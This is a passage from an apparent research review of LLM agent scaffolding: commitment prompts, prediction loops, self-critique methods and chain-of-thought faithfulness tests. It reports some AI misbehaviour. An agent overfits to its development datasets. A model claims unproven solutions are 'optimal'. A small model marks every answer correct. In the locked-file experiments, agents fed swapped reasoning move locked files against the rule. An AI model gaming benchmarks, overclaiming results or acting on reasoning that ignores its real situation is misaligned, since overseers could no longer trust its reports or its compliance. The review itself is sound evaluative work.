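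Mehta and Datta's earlier runs, which had no inserted text and used stricter scoring, help explain this. The agent got 64 questions right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten, so most of its errors came from questions it always failed. Making the runs more consistent can't fix those errors. It can help only on questions the agent sometimes gets right, and even on those the agent may settle on the wrong answer. For example, if the refund agent usually misreads a flexible ticket as a basic fare and then commits to applying the basic-fare rule, it will refuse the refund more consistently than before.

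The question-level results show some sign of this danger. Accuracy tended to fall slightly on the questions where the commitment instruction reduced variability most, with a correlation of −0.32. Mehta and Datta advise against applying the instruction generally, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

### Predicting the result of each experiment

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tried to automate the design of algorithms by making an agent follow the scientific method. The agent ran on the model GLM-4.7, and its task was to write a program that finds DNA motifs, the short patterns at which a particular protein tends to bind. It worked in rounds:

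1. The agent writes a hypothesis about why some change to the program should help.
2. It predicts a range for the new score and saves the prediction to a file.
3. It changes the code.
4. The evaluation software scores the program on 15 datasets and reports the result for each.
5. At the start of the next round, the agent compares its prediction with the result and tries to explain any difference. Smith calls this step reconciliation.

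In one of Smith's examples, the agent expects a variable motif width to raise the score for one protein by 0.01 to 0.02. The score instead falls by 0.03, and the agent concludes that the scoring function penalises long motifs. The agent also records what it has learned about causes in a notebook, which it can use in later rounds.

The loop produced a program that scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster. The score is the chance that a program ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy. To test whether the method was responsible, Smith removed parts of it and measured what changed.

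### The ablation

Each version of the agent had ten runs with the same model and starting program, and a budget of 15 evaluated programs per run. Some runs exceeded this budget, so there are two sets of scores. The figures below are averages of each run's best score on the 15 development datasets.

| Version of the agent | After 15 programs | Over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 0.794 | 0.803 |
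| Full scaffold with a forced worksheet | 0.807 | 0.818 |
| No predictions | 0.843 | 0.848 |
| No reconciliation | 0.854 | 0.857 |
| No scaffold | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 | not applicable |

The version with no scaffold kept the loop and the detailed feedback but omitted the prescribed scientific steps. The minimal prompt contained only the problem, the evaluation interface, the starting program and the most recent attempt.

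A loop that keeps its best program will usually improve over 15 rounds even if the agent learns nothing, because it gets 15 chances. Smith therefore collected 114 independent attempts with the full-scaffold prompt and 88 with the no-scaffold prompt. A simulation repeatedly drew 15 attempts from one of these pools and kept the best. The best attempt averaged about 0.846 for both pools, so a loop has to score higher than that to show that iterating helped.

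The full scaffold and the version with the forced worksheet both did clearly worse than independent attempts. The version without predictions did about as well as independent attempts. The version without reconciliation did better than one pool of independent attempts but only marginally better than the other (p = 0.052). Only the minimal prompt clearly beat both pools.

Smith attributes the poor result to the model drawing mainly on what it learned in training, so that a fresh attempt works as well as careful deliberation about the last one. The data fit this explanation for the full scaffold, but less well for the minimal prompt, where the agent saw its last attempt and improved on it more than fresh attempts would have. By this measure, it seems that building on the last program helped but the prescribed reasoning about it did not.

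### Tokens and prediction accuracy

A run with the full scaffold used about 111 million tokens, 7 to 8 times as many as 15 independent attempts, which used about 15 million in total. A run with the minimal prompt used 6.9 million. Most of the full scaffold's tokens went to rereading the files and history it had accumulated. Writing the hypotheses and predictions used few of them, since explicit reasoning made up about 2.5% of the total and all output about 4%.

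The full scaffold was also inefficient, using 18.6 million tokens for each 0.01 of improvement over its first program, compared with 3.8 million for the version without predictions and 0.36 million for the minimal prompt. The best score in a full-scaffold run depended heavily on the first score, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two.

The agent's predictions were poor. The actual score fell inside the predicted range between 32% and 61% of the time, depending on which of five versions of the agent made the prediction. In four versions, most misses were overestimates of the program's score. In the fifth, which used the forced worksheet, misses were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. Predictions did not improve over the course of a run in any version.

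The version without reconciliation hit its predicted range 32% of the time, while the four versions that reconciled their predictions did so 49% to 61% of the time. Looking back at old predictions may have helped the agent make better new ones, but any such improvement didn't lead to better programs, because the version without reconciliation scored higher than the full scaffold. The comparison of hit rates is also loose, since an agent can hit its range more often just by making the range wider.

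### What the ablation can show

These results don't prove that predicting does harm. With ten runs per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more. Over the whole run, removing predictions raised the score by 0.045 and removing reconciliation raised it by 0.054, both too small to detect reliably. The minimal prompt beat the full scaffold by 0.088, which is large enough to detect, but it also left out nearly everything else, so the gain can't be attributed to the missing predictions. In the version without predictions, the agent also no longer listed possible obstacles before each test, so even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting.

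Some of the comparisons were also not part of the original plan. Before the first run, Smith registered a plan to test whether removing a part lowered the score. The scores rose instead, so Smith stopped those tests as futile and reports the reversal as post hoc. Smith later added the forced worksheet without registering it, so its result is exploratory. Smith also added the minimal prompt later, through one of twelve dated amendments to the plan.

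The ranking largely disappeared on a held-out benchmark of 53 datasets. The best program from the full scaffold scored 0.877, the best from the minimal prompt 0.874, and the best independent attempt 0.876. These scores come from the best of many programs, so they are weak evidence of what a typical run would produce. Still, they suggest that the minimal prompt's large lead on the development datasets mostly didn't carry over to other datasets.

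In one run without the scaffold, for example, as the agent's development score climbed, its held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. The agent had evidently begun to exploit features of the 15 development datasets. A high development score may therefore reflect such exploitation, which also weakens the case that the full scaffold made the agent worse at designing programs.

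All of this evidence comes from one researcher working on one problem with one model. It shows no measurable gain from making an agent predict its results. One problem is far too little evidence for Smith's broader conclusion that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what a model already knows.

### Committing to an answer too early

An output format can also force an agent to commit, by asking for an action before the agent has written much reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* tested such a format on a single question. A user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the model must say whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

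The model was Qwen3-8B, and the format was STAR, which has slots for Situation, Task, Action and Result. Some prompts also assigned the model an advisor role or included a user profile stating that the car was in the driveway. Each cell in the table gives the share of wrong answers in 20 sampled runs.

| System prompt | Native reasoning off | Native reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
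| Role | 90% | 90% |
| Role and STAR | 100% | 100% |
| Role and profile | 100% | 85% |
| Role, STAR and profile | 100% | 85% |

The model was wrong in every run with the role and the STAR format, and in 36 of 40 runs with the role alone. That difference of four answers could easily be chance. Another prompt without the format also had a 100% failure rate, and one with it had a rate of 85%, so the evidence against an early action slot is weak.

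Native reasoning barely helped. In an early version of the experiment with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reasoning runs had a lower share of wrong answers, between 45% and 95%, but 31 of them had run out of tokens before answering. The apparent benefit vanished when the limit rose to 4,096 tokens.

Earlier work by the same researcher found the opposite effect, with STAR raising accuracy. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the same question to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was right in none of 20 runs when the prompt contained only the role, and in 17 when STAR was added. It was right in only 6 when the prompt instead added the user profile, which included the car's location.

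Jo credits the Task slot, which makes the model state a goal before it recommends anything. In all 17 correct answers, the stated task was mainly about getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it was about getting the person there. This explanation is plausible, but Jo based it on the same answers it is meant to explain, so it needs to be tested on new ones. The Action slot in STAR comes after two slots where the model can identify what matters, but whether it does may depend more on the model than on the format.

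When the model got the question wrong, it got a follow-up question about how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected itself at least 95% of the time without STAR, but corrected only two of its three mistakes with STAR. That could mean a structured argument is harder to abandon, but three mistakes are too few to tell.

The order of the text may matter more than the format. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested STAR on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with native reasoning off. With STAR in a ten-line prompt, the model was right in all 20 runs, and then in all 100 runs in a second set. Jo then added the same STAR instructions to a real interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long and told the model to lead with specifics. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with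 another.

In a separate trial, the model opened with the short answer "Walk", worked through STAR, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by telling the user to drive. Jo takes this as evidence that the long prompt made the model answer before it reasoned. This trial was probably not typical. In the 20 runs that were all wrong, the model never mentioned that the car had to be there, so it wasn't reasoning correctly after a hasty answer. The long prompt also gave the model the role of a job candidate and set a reply length of 30 to 60 words, and either of these could have lowered accuracy. Testing a ten-line prompt with a single instruction to answer first would have separated these explanations.

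The refund agent's form is safer if the fields for the booking time, the current time and the fare rule come before the decision. Putting "refund or refuse" first saves nothing, and the agent may then use the rest of the form to justify its choice.

### When advance commitment helps

Results for commitment are better when software enforces it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared two uses of an agent's plan. In one, an ordinary ReAct agent had the plan in its context but could ignore it. In the other, the agent chose one of four types of plan, and control software made it follow that type. Enforcement raised success from 48% to 92% on the household tasks of ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified.

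The agent had written a plan in both conditions, so these gains come from the control software, not from writing. They may not all come from commitment either. The best plan type on ALFWorld was search, in which the agent carries out several candidate plans and a judge picks the best result. This resembles the repeated attempts that did well against Smith's full scaffold, although Oota and colleagues gave every condition the same execution budget. The fixed plan, which the agent must follow unchanged, is the closest to pure commitment, and it was not the best type on either benchmark.

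For every combination of model and benchmark, agents did worse when they chose which type of plan to commit to than when they always used the best single type. A builder who wants to enforce a plan should therefore probably test the types and choose one, at least when the tasks are similar.

Committing early can also save model calls without changing the success rate. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to find a coin in a set of rooms without knowing how the rooms connected. Cautious agents planned only as far as they could see. Bold agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned when a move failed. Both solved similar shares of the problems, but the bold agents made many more failed moves.

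Bold planning reduced calls only slightly when the agents had nothing to base their guesses on. When the bold agents received accurate statistics about the layouts, for example that one room was west of another 83% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents. Huang and colleagues point out that the cautious agents never received the statistics, so the reduction came from better information as well as bolder planning. The models also treated the statistics almost as facts, and the experiment did not test the effect of wrong statistics.

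The consequences of a failed action therefore matter a great deal. An agent that tries a blocked move in a maze needs one more call. A refund agent that assumes a fare type because most customers have it might pay out money that the airline can't recover. It could sensibly use the assumption to decide what to look up first, but it should check the fare type before it pays.

Predictions of an action's result are likewise useful only if they are accurate enough. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which several powers move at the same time. Before each move, the agent generated several candidate actions, a language model predicted the board after each one, and the agent chose the best. When the model was given all the other players' upcoming moves, the agent gained more territory as the number of candidates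 grew. Without that information, as in a real game, the same model gave the agent almost no advantage.

Training can improve predictions where prompting doesn't. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained through reinforcement learning to predict how an environment would respond to its actions. The model had made some predictions in its native reasoning before this training, but afterwards it made them systematically before acting. On command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3% among turns in which the model made one. When asked to fix a mail server before the training, the model got the order of the server's checks wrong, tried one useless fix after another and ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before looking at the routing table, and it changed the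 right setting. The training may also have taught the model other useful things about these environments, so better predictions may not fully explain its success.

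## Success rates when agents criticise their own work

An agent that reviews its own work can correct a mistake, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Self-critique has mostly failed when the agent had only its own text to review. It has often helped when the agent also had outside feedback, such as a failed test, a tool error or a reward, or when a second model wrote the critique.

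### Repairs and spoiled answers

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent gets right before the review. The review repairs a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, so the change in accuracy is

(1 − p)f − ph.

Suppose the refund agent decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, then rereads every decision. If it corrects 20% of its wrong decisions (f = 0.2) and spoils 10% of its right ones (h = 0.1), it fixes 0.2 × 30 = 6 cases and spoils 0.1 × 70 = 7, leaving 69 correct. Accuracy falls even though the agent corrects wrong decisions at twice the rate it spoils right ones, because it started with more than twice as many right decisions as wrong ones.

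The review breaks even when (1 − p)f = ph. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)h gives

f/h = p/(1 − p).

The more accurate an agent already is, the more selective its self-critique has to be. To break even, the repair rate must equal the spoiling rate at p = 0.5, and must be 2.33 times the spoiling rate at p = 0.7, 9 times at p = 0.9 and 19 times at p = 0.95.

Outside feedback helps because it shows the agent which answers to change. Suppose the agent flags a share a of its wrong answers and fixes a share r of those, so that f = ar. Suppose it also flags a share b of its right answers and spoils a share s of those, so that h = bs. An agent with only its own text has to find the error using the same model, and often the same misreading, that produced it. A reliable test raises a and lowers b even if the agent's judgement is no better. If the agent stops whenever the test passes, b is zero and the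 review can't lower accuracy. An error message may also contain a fact the agent lacked, for example that the airline has already refunded the booking.

### Reflexion

The best-known early method of this kind is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent attempts a task, writes a short reflection if it fails, and tries again with the reflection in its context. In one household game from ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then tried to use a lamp at desk 2. The agent wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1, and its next attempt succeeded.

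The agent with reflections completed 130 of the 134 games over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that simply restarted after each failure stopped improving after six or seven rounds. This favours reflection over plain retries, at least when the number of attempts is equal. But the agent didn't have to judge its own success, because the game signalled when a task was complete. A hand-written rule triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps.

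On HotpotQA questions, the success rate of a ReAct agent using GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51%, but the agent received feedback after each attempt on whether its answer matched the correct one. A refund agent doesn't have access to that feedback.

On programming problems, the agent wrote and ran its own unit tests. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval, so the agent more often stopped before it had a correct program.

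Shinn and colleagues also removed reflection and tests in turn, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. The unmodified model solved 60%. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, tests without reflection left it at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%. They attribute the drop to the agent continuing to make harmful edits because it couldn't tell when its program was already right. The drop and the rise are each only four problems, so these results are suggestive at best.

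Outside feedback wasn't always enough either. On WebShop, a simulated shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving or writing useful reflections. The reconciliation step in Smith's experiment also used real feedback and brought no measurable gain.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed how much of the early success had depended on knowing the correct answer. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

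| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, with answer key | Reviewed twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (math) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K (math) | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The answer key sets h to zero, so every gain in the middle column comes from repairs. With the key, GPT-4 repaired 44% of its errors on GSM8K. Its initial accuracy was 95.5%, so the same repair rate without the key would raise accuracy only if the model spoiled fewer than about 2% of its right answers. Without the key, it lost 6.5 points, so it must have spoiled at least 6.8% of them.

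The prompt partly explains GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It told the model to find problems with its answer, and because the wrong options often look relevant, the model switched to them. Accuracy fell less with more neutral prompts. When GPT-4-Turbo was told that its answer might be either correct or incorrect, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, then rose to 90.0%. The net loss was three correct answers out of 200 questions, which could be chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that self-correction failed to help these models than that it always hurt them.

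Some earlier gains also came from badly written first prompts. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, reportedly raised scores from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that involved writing text with 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all the words, but the critique prompt did. When Huang and colleagues added this instruction to the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Anthropic's think-tool test has the same weakness.

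### Comparing at equal numbers of samples

Self-critique takes extra model calls, which an agent could use for extra attempts instead. Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, with self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. With six responses each, debate scored 83.2% on GSM8K and self-consistency scored 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and self-consistency scored 88.2%. Debate beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, only because it had more answers to combine.

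Responses vary in length, so methods that generate the same number of responses may use different amounts of compute. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every generated token, including those in critiques. Mirzaei sampled 16 independent answers to each question, used them to work out how accurate majority voting would be with any given number of tokens, and then tested whether each method beat voting that used the same number. The tests covered three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks.

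None of the methods reliably beat voting in any of 36 comparisons. Methods that involved self-inspection did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons. The difference was reliable in ten of these, but in only two after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried three times were still 3.6 to 10.1 points worse than voting.

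In the original Reflexion, the model decides whether to retry. The smallest model marked every answer correct and never retried, so f and h were both zero. Its score was still respectable, so a builder who looked only at the score might have thought the reflection was working.

Larger models lost less accuracy by choosing among their own finished answers. Mirzaei had each model write eight answers and pick the best, then compared its pick with the most common of the eight. The most common answer was more accurate by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks for the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest, where the difference could be chance. The result may therefore not hold for frontier models, which are far larger and may be much better at judging their own work.

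Voting also works only when answers can match. The refund agent could vote on "refund" or "refuse" before it acts, but two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a coding agent needs another way to choose. *Critique-Coder* (2025) tested self-critique for this purpose, using a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to critique code. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem and 64 critiques of each solution, and the experimenters picked the solution with the most favourable critiques. This selection did not improve performance. *Critique-Coder* suggests that the training helps while the model is still reasoning towards an answer, and that a finished answer without its reasoning gives the critic too little information.

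### Coding agents with feedback

More recently, *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared reflection with fresh attempts on 12 current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agent had to write a program that solves a large optimisation problem by a prescribed method, which splits it into a master problem and smaller subproblems. The program had to run within 60 seconds, produce a valid solution and come within 1% of the best possible result. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, read the code to check that it used the method and contained no unproved claims.

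Both policies started from the same first attempt. After a failure, the regeneration policy started again from the original task. Under the reflection policy, the same model read the failed code, its output and the judge's explanation, then wrote advice for the next attempt. That attempt received both the advice and the old code. Retries succeeded 66% of the time with reflection and 39% with regeneration. These figures are repair rates per retry, and because the agent retried only failed programs, it had no chance to turn a correct program into a wrong one.

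The advantage depended heavily on the feedback. When the judge identified a defect in the method, the next reflection attempt passed every check in 41 of 44 cases. Most of reflection's remaining failures were programs that merely missed the target score, for which the only feedback was that the score must improve.

One model also strongly influenced the result. The judge rejected 64 regenerated programs and only 5 that followed a reflection, but Claude Sonnet 5 wrote at least 48 of the 64. It usually erred by labelling a solution "optimal" without proof. The rules allowed it to label such a solution "feasible", so changing one word may sometimes have fixed the program. Many models had little to repair, since seven passed more than 90% of the problems on the first attempt. After ten attempts, nine models had solved every problem without reflection and ten had done so with it.

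Cheng and colleagues gave both policies the same number of attempts but did not match their token use, and each reflection adds a model call. The regenerating agent also saw neither the judge's explanation nor its old code. A third policy that gave the agent both, without a written diagnosis, would show how much the reflection itself contributed. The experiment is good evidence that specific feedback helps, but weaker evidence that writing about the feedback does.

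Repeated revision may also soon stop helping. In pilot runs for *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), the rate of improvement had collapsed by round 1. The study then gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues. Its comparison between kinds of feedback was too noisy to interpret, because the ranking of the conditions reversed for the weaker model under stricter scoring.

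*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a single agent that kept making small edits to the same code as its conversation grew, with little improvement. Restarting it in a fresh session broke this loop. The same experiments provided evidence that self-checking helped, with agents working for longer and running more tests against a reference program. The effect depended on the model generation. Newer models increasingly check their work without extra scaffolding, so an added checkpoint may help them less.

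### Critique by a second model

A separate critic model may not share an agent's mistakes, but it still has to detect them. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small models trained to criticise the work of larger coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, all six agents did better with a trained critic than with none. Training on example critiques raised the share of solved issues by 1.2% to 14.4% over an untrained critic of the same size. Further training on pairs of better and worse critiques added 0.6% to 5.0%.

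The comparison with an untrained critic holds the extra step constant, so the difference must come from the quality of the critique. It doesn't show whether the agents would have done as well by using the critic's tokens for more attempts. But it does suggest that, for builders who want a second opinion, the choice of critic matters more than how the agent is told to reflect.

### Self-auditing before the agent commits

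Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, propose a self-audit called SAVER, which checks an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it or stores it in memory. It works in five steps:

1. The model answers the question in four personas, which reason in different ways, such as stating assumptions first or evidence first.
2. A selection procedure picks two of the four answers, favouring reasoning that is usable and differs in structure.
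3. The model audits each step for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and unjustified inferences. For each fault, it records the step, the evidence and a test that a correction must pass.
4. The model edits only the faulty steps and audits the result again, for up to ten rounds.
5. The agent commits to the answer with the best score for quality, minus a penalty for any remaining faults.

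In one example, the question is how many seats an arena has. One persona guesses 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The audit flags the guess as unjustified, and the repair replaces it with a figure from a source.

Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on six question-answering benchmarks, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. An exact match is an answer identical to the reference. The last column gives the average number of faults the auditor found in the final reasoning.

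| Method | Exact match (%) | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 34.8 | 2.65 |
| Chain of thought | 38.3 | 1.98 |
| Self-Refine | 40.8 | not reported |
| Best of two answers | 42.9 | not reported |
| Multi-agent debate | 43.1 | 1.33 |
| SAVER | 43.7 | 0.37 |
| SAVER without the audit | 43.8 | 1.37 |
| SAVER without the repair | 44.0 | 1.56 |

SAVER beat chain of thought by 5.4 points, but accuracy was no lower without the audit, so the audit doesn't explain the gain. Most of the improvement probably comes from generating several answers and choosing one, since taking the better of two answers came within a point of SAVER. SAVER had the highest exact-match score in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and its difference from the best rival ranged from −0.5 to +0.9 points.

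The audit greatly reduced the number of faults found. But the same auditing procedure both guided SAVER's repairs and counted the faults, which favours SAVER over methods that had no access to the auditor's criteria. Human readers who didn't know which method had produced the reasoning would give a fairer count. Yuan and colleagues also call reasoning "faithful" when the available evidence supports each step, so fewer faults don't show that the reasoning accurately describes why the agent chose its answer.

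### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Self-assessment did better on a different task in *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026). When something goes wrong in a group of agents working together, the agents must identify which of them, or which other component, caused it. Each agent reviews its own behaviour and that of the others, then votes in private.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared four versions to find out which steps helped. In the first, agents voted directly from the session log. In the second, they wrote their own assessments before voting. The third added reading everyone else's assessments, and the fourth added questioning one another. The researchers tested three models on three benchmarks: Who&When (short logs from varied tasks), RehabTeam (a simulated clinic) and TradingAgents (a simulated investment firm with twelve agents). The table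 shows the change in accuracy from each added step, in percentage points, with the range across the three models.

| Benchmark | Writing a self-assessment | Sharing the assessments | Questioning one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | −4.1 to −0.8 | −3.3 to +2.5 | 0.0 to +4.1 |
| RehabTeam | +1.3 to +31.3 | −5.3 to +1.3 | −16.0 to −13.3 |
| TradingAgents | +2.0 to +29.4 | −49.0 to −12.7 | −3.9 to +30.4 |
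| Average of all nine | +8.6 | −12.9 | +0.4 |

Self-assessment often helped by making agents accuse fewer suspects. On TradingAgents, the smallest model accused an average of 7.6 of the 15 components per vote when it voted from the log. When it wrote an assessment first, the average fell to 0.5 because more than half of the agents abstained. Nearly all the remaining votes were right.

The average loss from sharing assessments comes almost entirely from the TradingAgents benchmark, and without it the loss would be less than one point. The trading sessions included a data feed that contained financial results from the future. This was harmless, but most assessments mentioned it. After reading one another's assessments, agents kept their own suspect but added the analyst who used the feed. That analyst then received at least as many votes as the real culprit. A builder who wants several critiques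 should therefore probably collect them before the critics see one another's work, though the size of the loss may be specific to these sessions.

In all nine combinations, the version with private self-assessments also beat a single model that read the whole log. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the voting procedure used the true number of culprits to decide how many components to name, while the single model had to infer that number. The comparisons between the four versions don't have this problem.

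Identifying which agent made a mistake is quite different from acting well. The agents in *POIROT* look back at a finished session, so they already have the evidence of what happened, and a wrong accusation doesn't undo a correct action. They also vote from separate roles and contexts, which gives them some of the benefit of independent samples. A team of refund agents might work out afterwards that the agent reading the fare rules had made the mistake, but the airline would already have paid the refund. *POIROT* did not test whether the agents would have completed the original task more often if they had assessed themselves along the way.

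## What happens when the written reasoning is edited or replaced

A checkpoint can raise an agent's success rate even if the agent doesn't act on what it wrote there. To test whether the agent acts on the text, experimenters change the text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the next action changes. With the refund agent, they would stop the run just after the agent writes its note, then edit the note and leave the booking record and fare rules unchanged.

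The experimenter replaces the agent's written reasoning with another text, keeps the situation the same, and counts how often the agent's action changes. The share of decisions that change is the flip rate, and its meaning depends on the replacement. Cutting text tests whether the agent needs it, and inserting an error tests whether the agent acts on the error. Swapping in reasoning written for a different situation tests whether the agent follows the text or the facts of its actual situation.

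A model's output is usually partly random, so some decisions would change even if the written reasoning stayed the same. Experimenters can prevent this with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, or measure how often decisions change by chance.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) popularized these edits, testing them on multiple-choice questions. The effect on the answers varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended less on their written reasoning. A model may be able to answer such a question without writing out any reasoning first. An agent's situation changes as it works, so it may depend more on its written reasoning.

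### Swapped reasoning in the locked-file task

*Computation, Not Memory* tests this with a small file system containing three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. The first message lists whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work out which files are locked from the history, but has to combine several messages.

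The experimenters made two copies of a saved history that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. The model wrote its reasoning for each copy, and the experimenters then swapped the two pieces of reasoning before the model issued its next command, using greedy decoding. The file's lock status stayed the same in some pairs and switched once before the decision in others, so that the agent had to update what it had read at the start.

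The table shows how many times the agent moved the file when it was in fact locked, which breaks the rule.

| Model and type of pair | Pairs | No reasoning | Own reasoning | Reasoning for the other copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, lock never changed | 114 | 4 | 0 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B, lock switched once | 122 | 17 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lock never changed | 104 | 9 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lock switched once | 303 | 98 | 7 | 12 |

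Once the reasoning was in place, the true state of the lock made almost no difference to whether Qwen3-8B moved the file. When reasoning written for an unlocked file was swapped into a history where the file was locked, the agent moved it in 43 of 114 pairs (38%). With the same reasoning in its original history, where the file was unlocked, the agent moved it in 45. After a switch, the corresponding figures were 39 and 37. The 38% doesn't mean that the agent followed the swapped text only 38% of the time, because it doesn't always move an unlocked file at once either.

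Qwen3.5-9B behaved differently after a switch. Its own reasoning cut the number of forbidden moves from 98 to 7, but didn't make it move unlocked files more often (12 pairs, against 13 without reasoning). It made so few moves under either text that swapping them could hardly change anything. In a related test, this model often checked the lock instead of moving the file, which is sensible and may explain the low numbers.

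The experimenters also edited only the sentences in the model's reasoning that stated whether the file was locked. This changed the move in just one pair. The agent seems to follow the conclusion and plan in its text more than any single fact. If someone changes "23 hours 20 minutes" to "25 hours" in the refund agent's note but leaves "so I will pay the refund" at the end, the agent may well pay. Editing one figure can therefore make the reasoning look less influential than it is.

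### Updating a fact and recalling one

In complete runs of the task, reasoning before each command reduced the share of attempted moves and deletions that hit a locked file from 22.8% to about 2% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Most of this benefit remained when the software deleted each piece of reasoning before the next turn. Old reasoning helped mainly when the agent wrote none of its own, or when the episode was twice as long.

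Notes can also go out of date. In one test, the history contained a correct note that a file was unlocked, followed by an announcement that its lock had switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases. It did so in only 10 when the experimenters removed its notes, so the stale note made it less safe. With the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the file's lock had also switched earlier, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In a rerun, numbering the announcements so that the model could tell them apart cut these errors from 26 to 13.

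When the experimenters asked Qwen3-8B directly whether a file was locked, it showed the same weakness. They scored its answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without reasoning, it scored 0.99 when the file's last stated lock status was still current, but 0.28 when that status was outdated, because it favoured the old value. With reasoning, its score on outdated statuses rose to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on outdated statuses with or without reasoning.

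Besides helping with updating, reasoning apparently helps Qwen3-8B apply facts it already has. When the model acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 forbidden attempts on log files involved a file that the history had last described as locked and whose status hadn't changed since, so there was nothing to update. The model could recall the lock correctly when asked and still try to move the file.

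This and another control both count against the idea that a checkpoint works as a reminder. In the other control, the experimenters placed different texts just before the command in 400 saved histories. The figures show how many of the model's attempted moves or deletions hit a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
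| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| Accurate table of all the locks | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The accurate table lowered violations per attempt, but the models made many more attempts, so total violations barely fell for one model and rose for the other. Pasting the right facts next to the decision was a poor substitute for reasoning. The control did not test a scaffold that pastes in the rule as well as the facts. Both models are small, and a larger one might use the table properly.

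### Filler controls

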